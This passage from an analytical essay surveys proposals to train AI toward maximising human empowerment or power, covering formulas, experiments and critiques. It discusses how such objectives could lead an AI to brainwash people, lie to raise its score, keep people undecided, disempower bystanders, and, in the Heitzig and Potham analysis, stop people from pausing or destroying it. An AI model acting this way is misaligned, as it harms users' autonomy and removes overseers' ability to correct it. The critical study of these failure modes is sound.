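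Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to create wealth for her directly. That may often be the more efficient plan, but the AI could carry out both, and his post gives it a reason to. He writes that using clever words to move people towards greater empowerment looks like "low hanging fruit", and that human minds could eventually become the limit on human empowerment, at which point the AI would seek to change them. He expects such changes to be in people's long-term interest because of instrumental convergence. But instrumental convergence concerns the best means to goals that people already have, whereas brainwashing replaces those goals.

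Under plain channel capacity, brainwashing a person to be more ambitious does not raise her empowerment. Suppose she could take any of eight jobs but would seriously consider only two. Her empowerment is three bits both before and after the brainwashing, because the maximum covers everything she could do. Cannell's remedy for the password problem can change this. If the AI counts only what she is likely to do, her empowerment rises from one bit to three. This measure of her power is more realistic, but it can give the AI a reason to brainwash her.

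Another possible defence is that the brainwashed woman is no longer the same person. Cannell requires the AI to find the same individual in every future it predicts, and he attributes some imagined disasters to a failure to recognise her. If the AI treated brainwashing as the end of her existence, her empowerment would fall to zero and the formula would rule out brainwashing her. But the AI would still have to count her as the same person after the philosophy lesson, which also changes what she cares about. It would need to know which changes in values leave someone the same person, which is very close to knowing which influences are legitimate.

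### Goals that are still unsettled

Byrnes doubts that an AI's understanding of its own case would help it with the human case, even if that understanding were perfect. An AI that wants paperclips will resist manipulation because there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. People, by contrast, don't fully know what they want from the long-term future and are still finding out. When they object to manipulation, they are expressing a preference about how that discovery should go, and the paperclip AI has no such process to protect.

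If the AI applied its own rule to people, it would guard whatever goals they had when it started. It would refuse the request for a philosophy lesson and regard a persuasive friend as an attacker. Cannell's AI, which seeks empowerment instead, would make the opposite mistake. It could accept any change in a person's values that left her with as much power as before. The paperclip conversion easily meets this condition, because someone who wants as many paperclips as possible has every reason to acquire money and factories.

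In the discussion of Byrnes's post, Cannell conceded that empowerment "is not the absence of being manipulated." Being empowered and not being manipulated are correlated, but an AI that maximises people's empowerment could find that manipulating them is the best way to increase their long-term potential. He added that any solution to alignment has to deal with this trade-off, and that parents face a mild version of it with their children.

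Cannell is right that other goals for AI run into the same difficulty, since an AI that aims at someone's health or happiness may also find manipulation useful. But the empowerment formula has no term for the harm that manipulation does, so the AI has nothing to weigh against manipulation's benefits. In the outside persuader case, the AI would shield the person from a friend who persuades her to give her savings to charity, just as it would from a cult that takes them. When giving her an unwelcome warning, it would choose whichever words best preserved her power, true or false. Parents who steer a child usually want the child to do well and also feel some reluctance to deceive, but Cannell's proposal has a counterpart only to the first of these motives.

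### Minds made of problem-solvers

John Wentworth offered a different reason to think that an AI might learn about manipulation from its own case. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, he argued that a natural design for a general intelligence is a module that divides a problem into pieces and hands them to copies of itself. A copy might make faster progress by overwriting another copy's goal so that both work on its own piece. If copies did this all the time, the system could never finish anything complicated, so any working system of this kind must stop its copies from manipulating each other. Wentworth suspects that there is one natural way to do this, which people may already use without understanding it, and that it could provide the exact definition of corrigibility and non-manipulation that Byrnes despairs of finding. He admits that his argument doesn't supply the definition.

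Byrnes answered with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater. The only quick method is the dryer's hottest setting, which would shrink it. A separate module in charge of drying might remove the obstacle by deleting her wish to look nice. This doesn't happen, Byrnes thinks, because the brain doesn't contain modules in that sense. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, where the viewer focuses on one patch while staying aware of the rest. The person with the sweater thinks about the dryer while still keeping in mind the evening, which is what she actually cares about.

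A reply in the thread corrected the example, saying that deleting the wish to look nice wouldn't get the sweater dry, but diverting attention from that wish might. It added that people do become so absorbed in a subgoal that they forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed that this happens, and said the person later notices she has missed her real goal, feels bad and learns to avoid the mistake.

The discussion didn't settle whether Wentworth's premise holds. One participant cited brain recordings as evidence that people devote most of the mind to one subgoal at a time, and thought that current language models mostly work the same way, although they can hand tasks to subagents. Another thought that the puzzle remains even if the mind has no modules. A person who needs to buy food will set herself a reminder, but will not consider making herself sick so that she gets hungrier and buys more. Nobody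 in the discussion could say exactly what keeps her from treating her future self as a mere tool.

A third suggestion was to give each solver a problem in which manipulation isn't an available action. A trip planner can choose "turn left at the light", but its list of actions doesn't include changing what the traveller wants. This is a plausible way to keep the parts of a mind from manipulating one another. It is less useful for an AI that talks to people, because the sentences it needs to explain things can also change what those people want.

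Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the rule that their parts follow may not suit people. The system that creates a part also gives it a goal, which the other parts need only leave unchanged. But nobody assigned a person her goals, and she may want help revising them. A rule against overwriting goals would again protect her from brainwashing, but it would also forbid the philosophy lesson.

In Byrnes's more modest lesson from human planning, the AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind as it plans, drop ideas that would bother her, and learn from times when it goes against her wishes by mistake. He thinks many people treat this as the obvious default plan, but he doesn't claim to know how to build it. For manipulation, the weakest part of the plan is learning from mistakes, because someone has to notice the mistake, and a supervisor whose wishes the AI has changed may see nothing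 to complain about.

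## Training assistants to raise a person's empowerment

Cannell's proposal needs a score for a person's empowerment that an AI can compute and learn to raise. Channel capacity takes too long to compute, because an AI that learns by trial and error needs a new score each time it acts. From 2020 onwards, researchers trained assistants on scores that are faster to compute. Most used *reinforcement learning*, in which the assistant tries out actions, receives a number called the *reward* after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. The reward was an estimate of the person's empowerment.

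Every such estimate assumes something about how the person behaves. Channel capacity assumes she behaves in whatever way would carry the most information. The scores that take less compute assume either that she acts at random or that she goes on acting as she does now, and the choice affects what the assistant learns.

### The spread of end states

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, started with a grid in which heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person on her way to a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know the goal. It simulated 1,000 futures and took the logarithm of the number of different end states as its estimate of her empowerment. The comparison system tried to infer her goal by keeping a list of candidates and updating their probabilities whenever she moved. These are the results of 100 trials in which she started in the middle of the grid with a block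 on each side, counting steps only in the trials that succeeded:

| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the person's real goal. She then waited beside the block, and her behaviour gave the assistant no further clues. An assistant that raised her empowerment instead avoided this failure, but she took nearly twice as long to reach the goal as she did when the assistant inferred it correctly.

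Counting end states doesn't work in continuous space, where nearly every end state is different. For a study with real people, Du and colleagues simulated ten futures with random actions and measured the variance of the end positions, a measure of how widely they scatter. Higher variance doesn't always mean more empowerment. If a person can end up only at two points ten metres apart, her actions carry at most one bit of information and the variance is 25. With ten possible end points a metre apart, her actions can carry 3.3 bits, but the variance is only about 8. Gusts of wind would also raise the variance while reducing her control. The measure works best when random disturbances are small and equally strong everywhere.

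The 20 participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot that couldn't see the flags adjusted their commands. Each participant played 50 rounds with a copilot trained in the ordinary way and 50 with one that also received a reward for empowerment. The empowerment reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. Participants found the game easier with the second copilot. They also rated their control higher, but that difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions asked.

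The copilot helped by steadying the craft, though this sometimes interfered with the player's sideways thrust. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Both copilots were also rewarded for landing, so the designers had already specified that the player wanted to land, but not where.

### Scores based on her actual behaviour

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn by observation, without a simulator for trying out random actions. Their assistant helps a "leader", another program that they trained beforehand and then froze. They estimate how much choice the leader has in three ways. The most direct is to count the states it might reach within a given number of steps. If the leader gives every action some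 chance, this count includes everything it could do, and when every action has only one possible result, its logarithm equals empowerment. They can also use the entropy of the leader's later state, so that unlikely states add little. The simplest estimate looks one step ahead and assumes that different actions lead to different states. The leader's *immediate choice* is then the entropy of its next action:

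Immediate choice = H(π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the leader takes action a in state s. A leader that is certain what to do scores zero, and one that picks among four directions at random scores two bits.

In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only while the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. Assistants that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch. In another grid, the apple lay in a dead end that the leader could enter without help. Some assistants with short horizons blocked the entrance, because the leader has few moves in a dead end. A longer horizon prevented this, but Franzmeyer and colleagues could check which settings worked because they knew the leader wanted the apple.

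For larger environments, the researchers used only immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents could take an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. Over five training runs, an assistant that raised the leader's immediate choice helped it about as much as an assistant that shared the leader's reward. A willing partner gives the leader more choice because the leader can sensibly head for any of several apples instead of having to wait at one. In a game of tag, three assistants trained on immediate choice protected the leader from pursuers better than three trained on the leader's own reward, probably because the first group received feedback at every step and not only when the leader was caught. In both games, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, which they couldn't do with a person.

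Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimated a similar quantity from observed behaviour alone. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between a person's current action and a later state, given how she and the assistant actually behave:

Effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is her action at time t, sₜ is the current state, s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, and γ is a discount factor.

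They estimate it with *contrastive learning*, which trains a neural network to recognise matching pairs. The network sees a situation, the person's action and a batch of later states, and learns to pick the state that really followed. Another network learns the same task without seeing her action. If seeing her action makes the real outcome easier to pick, then the outcome depended on what she did. The difference between the networks' scores approximates

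log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

and the assistant receives this as its reward. For the light switch that fails 10% of the time, used equally often in both positions, the value is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85, when the switch works and log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or −2.32, when it fails. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.53 bits, which matches the figure from the entropy formula. The networks can learn this from examples without a model of the switch.

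On the original grid with two blocks, this assistant eventually did as well as the one that used variance. On harder versions with up to ten blocks, it did far better than the variance-based assistant, which did worse than one that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program that imitated recorded play took the person's place. In a cramped kitchen, the pair averaged 91 points over 15 runs with the empowerment assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred the person's reward and 5 with one that used variance. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the empowerment assistant scored only 8.4, compared with 6.0 for a random one. It learned to wait for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a second pot was already nearly full.

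Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a discount factor close enough to 1, effective empowerment E puts a floor under the person's average reward J:

J ≥ (e / k) × √E

where e is about 2.72 and k measures how reliably she chooses the better action. The proof assumes that she could have any goal, with none favoured, and that every state remains reachable. Because J is an average over all those goals, a high score doesn't guarantee that a particular person gets what she wants. The floor also drops as k rises, so for a given E the theorem promises least to the people who choose most reliably.

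### When guessing scores higher than knowing

A score based on a person's actual behaviour has a clear advantage over channel capacity because it doesn't count options she never uses, such as the lucky password that unlocks a fortune or a board of useless toggles.

The drawback, as in the light-switch example, is that her score can rise merely because she acts more randomly. Suppose she faces two doors, and only one leads where she wants to go. If the doors are labeled, she always takes the correct one. Her choice is completely predictable, so her effective empowerment is zero. If the assistant removes the labels, she has to guess, and her effective empowerment rises to one bit because the doors still lead to different rooms. Her immediate choice also rises by one bit. Channel capacity is one bit with or without the labels.

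Honest information can lower the score for the same reason. She might go to the shop or stay at home, but once the AI tells her the shop has closed, she will almost certainly stay, so her next action carries less information.

The assistant can also raise the score by making the leader's best option worse. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader chooses better actions more often. A common formula for this makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options worth 3 and 1, the leader then takes the better one 88% of the time, and its immediate choice is 0.53 bits. If the assistant reduces the better option's value to 1, the leader takes each option half the time, and its immediate choice rises to one bit.

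The variance score avoids this problem because its simulated futures use random actions, regardless of what the person is likely to do. In the grid and kitchen experiments, the assistants mostly had physical ways to help, such as moving a block or fetching an ingredient. An assistant that controls what a person reads would have many more chances to leave her uncertain.

### Stopping at the programmer's decisions

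*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied effective empowerment to language models that complete code as a programmer types. These assistants often write too much. The programmer accepts a long block and then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess about what she wanted. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write the obvious part and stop when she has a decision to make.

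The Empower method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each following *token* (a word or piece of a word) was. The assistant then learns to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens had probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The combined probability is 0.85 after three tokens and 0.34 after four, so the assistant learns to write three and stop.

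The link with empowerment is an upper bound:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

When a token is easy to predict, the programmer exerts almost no influence by typing it and gives up little by letting the assistant type it. The method also depends on actual behaviour, because it uses the text that was written. But the assistant learns to imitate a fixed set of programs and is not rewarded for what the programmer does next, so training does not encourage it to make her less predictable.

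Like channel capacity, the bound doesn't measure how much a decision matters. An even chance of naming a variable "total" or "result" counts as one bit, although the program runs identically either way. Predictable decisions can also be important. If a manager approves 99% of payments, her next decision has only 0.08 bits of entropy, but the company asks her in order to catch the 1% she would reject. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to assistants that carry out predictable actions automatically, whereas in their coding experiments the programmer could still reject each suggestion.

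The first test used language models as the programmer on 554 competition problems. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems using Empower, compared with 7.0% using the best alternative, which had learned to always write the next 20 tokens. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, Empower reached 28.2% and the best alternative 17.0%. When Qwen3-8B assisted Llama-3.3-70B, the advantage was much smaller, at 21.8% against 19.8%, which is within the margin of error. The full results don't include a programmer model working alone, so they show how the assistants compare but not whether any of them helped.

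In a further study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the untrained model with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Fourteen people said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower.

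Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, and it made far fewer of them. The study had no untrained assistant with equally short suggestions, so some participants may simply have preferred brevity. Participants may also have received a different kind of help than the simulated programmers did, because Ellis and colleagues had lowered the probability threshold from about 0.8 to about 0.06 after a pilot study. The lower threshold lets the assistant continue through much less certain text.

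### Costs to bystanders

An assistant that gives one person more control can take it away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a paper first titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*, studied this by adding a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help. They define the disempowerment that the assistant causes as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

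where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, generates grids of five cells by five with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walk to their own goals by planned routes, and each goal reappears elsewhere once its owner has reached it. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer and serve the user's goal. They tested each kind with four sets of abilities, on 100 layouts per set. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

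| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there and freeing the bystander brought no reward. The goal-inferring assistants repeatedly froze bystanders who moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistants used an empowerment estimate that already assumes the bystander moves at random, so they had less to gain from stopping those movements.

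The difference between 27% and 96% is strong evidence that the objective matters, but the rates in between are harder to interpret. Under the definition, even a tiny loss counts. If the published rates also include tiny losses, an assistant that affected the bystander at random would score about 50%. The random reference assistant may also freeze the bystander sometimes, which would lower the baseline in the last row.

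The estimator also differs from the definition, which uses the policies that everyone actually follows. The estimator instead tries each possible first action and then simulates three steps in which everyone else moves at random. The estimate therefore reflects where the trained assistant has left the bystander, but not how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move. If the assistant always closed a door just as the bystander reached it, the estimator would simulate a random assistant that usually left the door open.

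Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. On 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment relative to the original in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight but offer no principle for choosing the weights. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take.

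### Options a person wants to give up

Myers and colleagues note that a couple who choose to have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and say that they don't want assistants to obstruct people from having children. Suppose the couple used to choose evenly among 16 destinations and can now choose evenly among only four. The information in their choice falls from four bits to two. Calculating the information from their actual behaviour doesn't remove the loss, because they really did visit all 16. The assistant's objective includes this loss but has no term for how much they wanted the child.

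The Lunar Lander copilot involved a simpler version of this conflict, since a player who lands gives up the option to keep flying. Its designers could keep it from hovering by rewarding landings and giving empowerment a small weight. A similar fix for a couple's assistant would require it to know that the couple wanted a child.

The same estimate of empowerment can also be used to reduce a person's control. Myers and colleagues point out that reversing one sign in the objective produces an agent that minimises a person's empowerment, and they imagine a politician using one against opponents. Better estimates would help that politician as much as the designers of assistants.

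### Goals the assistants could not change

None of these experiments let the assistant change the person's values. The tasks set the goals for the Lunar Lander players and the programmers, and the researchers supplied the policies that the simulated people followed. The results show that an assistant can sometimes help people without knowing exactly what they want, but they provide no evidence about whether it would manipulate people if it could.

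The code assistant came closest to having that opportunity, because a plausible but faulty suggestion can mislead a programmer about how to solve the problem. A high acceptance rate could hide such mistakes, so in the simulations Ellis and colleagues also scored the finished programs, giving no credit for incorrect ones. This can detect a bad plan when tests define success, but not a change in what the programmer wanted the program to do.

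An assistant rewarded for a person's effective empowerment could increase its reward by keeping her undecided if it could change her values, much as Cannell's AI could gain by making her more ambitious. For example, if she were almost sure that she wanted to be a nurse, the assistant might talk her into doubting that choice until several careers seemed equally attractive.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, defines disempowerment differently, partly by whether a person acts from distorted beliefs or from values that aren't authentically their own. This definition could count the induced doubt as a loss, but a person's authentic values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the study mainly measures each interaction's potential for disempowerment. It illustrates this potential with a doctor, who controls a patient's access to prescription drugs and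 also shapes the patient's understanding of their own health.

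## Power as the ability to reach many possible goals

Effective empowerment depends on what a person actually does, so it can rise when she becomes undecided. Another way to measure her control is to take many goals she might have and estimate how likely she would be to achieve each one if she wanted to. Someone who would succeed as either a nurse or a carpenter if she wanted to has a lot of *power* in this sense, and making her doubt which she prefers doesn't give her any more. Max Harms also defines power over a range of possible values, but with a different formula. A proposal called non-obstruction compares a person's success at each goal with her success if the AI did nothing.

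In 2025, Heitzig and Potham turned the idea into an objective for an AI, and they revised the objective a year later. Their AI doesn't try to find out what anyone wants, because they think people's goals change and can't be reliably inferred from behaviour.

### A goal and someone pursuing it

In the 2025 version, a goal is a set of states of the world. For example, a woman's goal to be a nurse by 2030 is the set of every possible state of the world in 2030 where she works as a nurse. The world either ends up in that set or it doesn't, so her success at any goal is a probability between 0 and 1. This keeps one person with extremely strong desires from outweighing everyone else.

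The AI then predicts what she would do if she had each goal. It assumes that with probability ν she acts out of habit, and that otherwise she compares her options and takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × Q)

where Q is how well the action seems to her to serve the goal, and β is how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she picks at random. Suppose one action is certain to achieve her goal and the rest are certain to fail. With β = 3 she picks the right one out of two 95% of the time, but the right one out of 20 only 51% of the time.

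Q also depends on what she expects of others. She expects other people to follow social norms and the AI to do the worst thing for her that it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham make this assumption about the AI to give it a reason to make promises, since each promise rules out something bad and makes it easier for her to plan. They don't claim that people are really so suspicious.

To compute V, her actual chance of reaching a goal, the AI replaces these expectations with its own policy and its own predictions about other people. A discount factor reduces V for goals that take longer to reach.

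### From many goals to one number

Her power W combines her chances of success at all the goals:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal g in the set, and ζ controls how much reliability matters. If she can choose among k goals and is certain to achieve whichever she picks, her power is log₂ k bits. Now compare someone who can reach two goals for certain with someone who can reach four with a probability of one half each, ignoring delays:

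| | Sum at ζ = 1 | Power at ζ = 1 | Sum at ζ = 2 | Power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals, each certain | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Four goals, each at ½ | 4 × ½ = 2 | 1 bit | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits |

At ζ = 1, the two people have equal power. At ζ = 2, the second person would need eight such goals to match the first. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1 so that the AI has a reason to reduce uncertainty, and they favour 2.

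Unlike channel capacity, this formula depends on whether she achieves her goal. With ζ = 2 and the light switch that fails 10% of the time, her power over the light is 0.70 bits. If someone wires the switch backwards without telling her, she succeeds only 10% of the time and her power falls to −5.6 bits, while the channel capacity stays at 0.53 bits. An AI that maximises her power therefore has a reason to tell her that the shop is closed and to mention the branch round the corner, as long as its model of her includes her beliefs.

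The queen whose servants ignore her orders again has three bits of power over eight dishes if the model includes her facial expressions.

An odder consequence of the preference for reliability is that the AI would rather decide for a person than let her guess. Suppose an AI can do task A or task B, and a person has two unlabelled buttons. If the AI labels them and commits to responding accordingly, a perfectly rational person gets whichever task she wants, and at ζ = 2 she has one bit of power. If it responds to the buttons but never tells her which is which, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit. If it ignores her and simply does A, her power is zero. The AI therefore does best by explaining the buttons and second best by ignoring her, although some people would prefer to guess.

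### Several people, over time

Let X stand for the sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of goals a person can reach. The AI's score at any moment is

U = −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η

where the sum runs over people. With ξ = 1 and η = 1, each person subtracts 1/X from the score. Going from one attainable goal to two therefore improves the score by ½, and going from 100 to 101 improves it by about 0.0001. Raising ξ makes the AI care more about whoever has least.

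Suppose two people have two goals each, so the score is −(½ + ½) = −1. If the AI leaves one person with a single outcome, she alone subtracts 1. The other person always subtracts something too, so nothing the AI gives him can bring the score back to −1.

The parameter η has the same effect across time. Suppose one person can reach two goals today and four tomorrow, while another can reach four today and two tomorrow. Each day subtracts ¾, for a total of 1½. If both could reach two goals today and four tomorrow, the days would subtract 1 and ½, for the same total. With η = 2, we square the daily figures before adding them, and the totals become 1.125 and 1.25, so the AI prefers the first arrangement, which is steadier. A discount factor γ again makes later days count for less.

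Finally, the AI maximises the long-term total "softly". It picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to (−Q_AI)^(−β_AI), where Q_AI is the expected total after an action and is always negative. With β_AI = 5, it takes an action that is twice as bad 32 times less often. Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it fully might push those aspects to terrible values. But an AI that maximises softly will sometimes choose an action that it knows is bad. They discuss a robot that has access to switches that would destroy the world and some chance of flipping them by mistake.

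They tested the objective in one small simulation. A locked door separated a simulated person from part of a grid, and the set of goals contained every open cell. With ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β_AI = 5, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. The grid had only one person in it, so they could not test how the robot would divide power among people.

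### How much the axioms settle

The 2025 formulas look somewhat arbitrary, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, tried to derive them from simple requirements. For one person's power, they require that:

- only her chances of success matter, not which goals they belong to
- raising any of those chances raises her power
- a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives her more power
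- adding a goal she cannot reach changes nothing
- a delay that reduces all her chances by the same factor doesn't change which of two situations gives her more power
- power over separate parts of life adds up, so one bit over dinner and two over work make three
- moving some chance of success from a harder goal to an easier one raises her power.

They prove that, assuming continuity, only the formula log₂ Σ V^ζ with ζ above 1 meets all of these, apart from the choice of unit. The result depends on the premises, and the last one is hard to accept. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of reaching an easy goal and a 40% chance of reaching a hard one. At ζ = 2 the sum is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If the AI makes the easy goal certain and cuts her chance of reaching the hard one to 20%, the sum rises to 1.04, even if the hard goal is the one she wants.

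A similar proof yields the formula for combining people. For the success probability, and for combining times and uncertain futures, the requirements leave several formulas open, and Heitzig and Potham choose among them for simplicity or for the incentives they create. The full chain in the new version is:

C = 1 if she has reached the goal, otherwise γ_h × the expected value of C at the next step

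I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over goals

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

L = −log₂ of the expected value of (Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ, summed over time

The quantities C and I replace V and W, respectively. P is everyone's power now, and L is everyone's power in the long run. The discount γ_h reduces C for every step a person has to wait. The new parameter ρ makes the AI avoid taking risks with people's future power.

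The paper also shows that a person's last choice is protected only against gains to a limited number of other people. If k others start with one bit each, no gain to them can justify taking away her only bit as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, she is protected against gains to one other person. With two others, the AI would take her last choice if it could raise each of them above two bits. Protecting her against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

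To do these calculations, the AI needs a model of what each action leads to, a set of possible goals, and a model of how people act given each goal. The 2025 equations for habits and errors now serve only as an example of how to model people's actions. Heitzig and Potham leave training such models to others. They also suggest using L as a constraint, so that an AI could help its user with ordinary tasks as long as it didn't expect people's long-run power to fall below its present level.

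### What such an AI would do

The predictions about behaviour rest on very different kinds of support.

| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Limits the number of options it offers | Proof for one person who errs according to the formula above |
| Asks for confirmation before obeying | Formula for one person, solved numerically |
| Commits itself openly to a plan | Proof for one perfectly rational person and an AI that always maximises |
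| Keeps a pause button working but disables a destroy button | Approximations and numerical calculations for one person |
| Opens a door and steps aside | Five simulated training runs |
| Deceives people about one another | Worked example from 2025 |
| Follows helpful social norms | Informal argument |
| Shares useful information and teaches skills | Intuition |

The result on options improves on channel capacity, under which more options are always better. The ideal number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or 19 for a person with β = 3 when ζ = 2. But she would pick the right option out of 19 only 53% of the time. Few people would consider this number ideal, since at ζ = 2 and any fairly high β it leads a person to choose wrongly about half the time.

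The results for confirmation are more sensible. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%, the AI scores best by asking her to confirm once. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham calculated that it should ask twice, but their formula left out the time a successful round of questions takes.

Their AI lets people pause it if it expects them to do so rarely, and usually prevents them from destroying it, because a destroyed AI can never help again. In the 2026 paper's numerical example, a person has a power of 100 with the AI's help and 90 without, and the AI keeps the pause button working if she would have it paused less than about one step in 11. But the calculation treats these figures as numbers of goals, although they are defined in bits, and a difference of 10 bits means 1,024 times as many goals. When I redo the calculation in bits, with ξ = η = ρ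 = 1, the AI keeps the button working only if she would have it paused less than about 0.1% of the time. An AI that helps people enormously would therefore have a strong reason to stop them from pausing it, and it would judge how much it helps by its own estimate.

It would protect people's own futures just as strongly. In an example from 2025, a person with about 100 attainable goals might want a pill that puts her into a permanent coma, and the AI gives it to her only if the chance that she takes it is below one in a million. This AI would also refuse JenniferRM's contented 500-year-old, as Cannell's would.

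The deception example is the most relevant to manipulation. Two people each choose whether to cooperate, and each has one goal. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability ¾. If only one does, the cooperator succeeds with probability ⅓ and the other succeeds for certain. If neither does, each succeeds with probability ⅙. Each person therefore does better by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to choose. If their beliefs are accurate, one cooperates and the other defects, and the AI's score is −(1 + 9) = −10 at ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1. If the AI convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate, and the score improves to about −3.6.

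Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total power. They also suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about one another and what the AI predicts. This would discourage this lie, but not lies about anything else, such as an exaggerated warning.

### Counting only goals worth having

Heitzig and Potham count any goal a person might conceivably have. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, count only goals that promote her well-being. They worry that an AI that does what people intend will also shape what they intend, so they want it to assess separately what people will be able to choose in future. They define a person's agency as

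F = Σ f(g)

where f scores each goal by its value for her long-term well-being and by her capacity to achieve it. To stop a large gain in one goal from hiding the loss of another, they multiply the new score of any goal that has become less valuable or less achievable by a penalty factor. The AI adds up the results for everyone its action affects, and maximises that total plus its estimate of how well the action fits its user's intentions.

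As written, the penalty disappears when a goal's score falls to zero. Suppose two goals score 10 each and the penalty multiplies any lowered score by 0.1. An action that raises one score to 15 and lowers the other to 9 gets 15 + 0.1 × 9 = 15.9, which is less than the 20 from doing nothing, so the AI doesn't take it. An action that raises one score to 25 and lowers the other to 0 gets 25 + 0.1 × 0 = 25, so the AI takes it. Subtracting a multiple of the loss instead would fix this.

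The simulations in the same paper illustrate the worry but don't test the formula proposed as a remedy. A simulated person chose 10,000 times among four actions with the same average reward, while random influences changed how much she valued each one. She kept choosing all four. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whichever action it thought she valued most and slightly raised its value to her, by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. By the end she was choosing almost only the action it recommended. The AI's nudges accumulated, while the random influences pushed in both directions and largely canceled out. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift her values preserved her options, but that limit is a different rule from the formula.

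Restricting the list to worthwhile goals also requires someone to judge what is good for her. Mitelut and colleagues expect AI systems to make more and more of these judgments, and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical start.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, take their standard from the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be. A person's *functionings* b, such as having safe shelter or reading, depend on her resources x, her own characteristics c, the society s she lives in, and the way f that she uses the resources:

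b = f(x; s, c)

A person's freedom is the set of all combinations of functionings (things a person can do or be) that she could have by choosing different resources and different ways to use them. A two-storey house gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs, but perhaps not to the same person at 90. Information counts as a resource, so telling someone about a job opening can add to her freedom.

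This model includes only functionings that matter to some plausible life plan, which rules out the board of useless toggles. It also sets a minimum for each area of life. London and Heidari object to measuring everything on a single scale of utility, because some interests should never be traded away for others. The same objection applies to measuring power in bits, because enough extra options at work can make up for losing a say over one's medical care.

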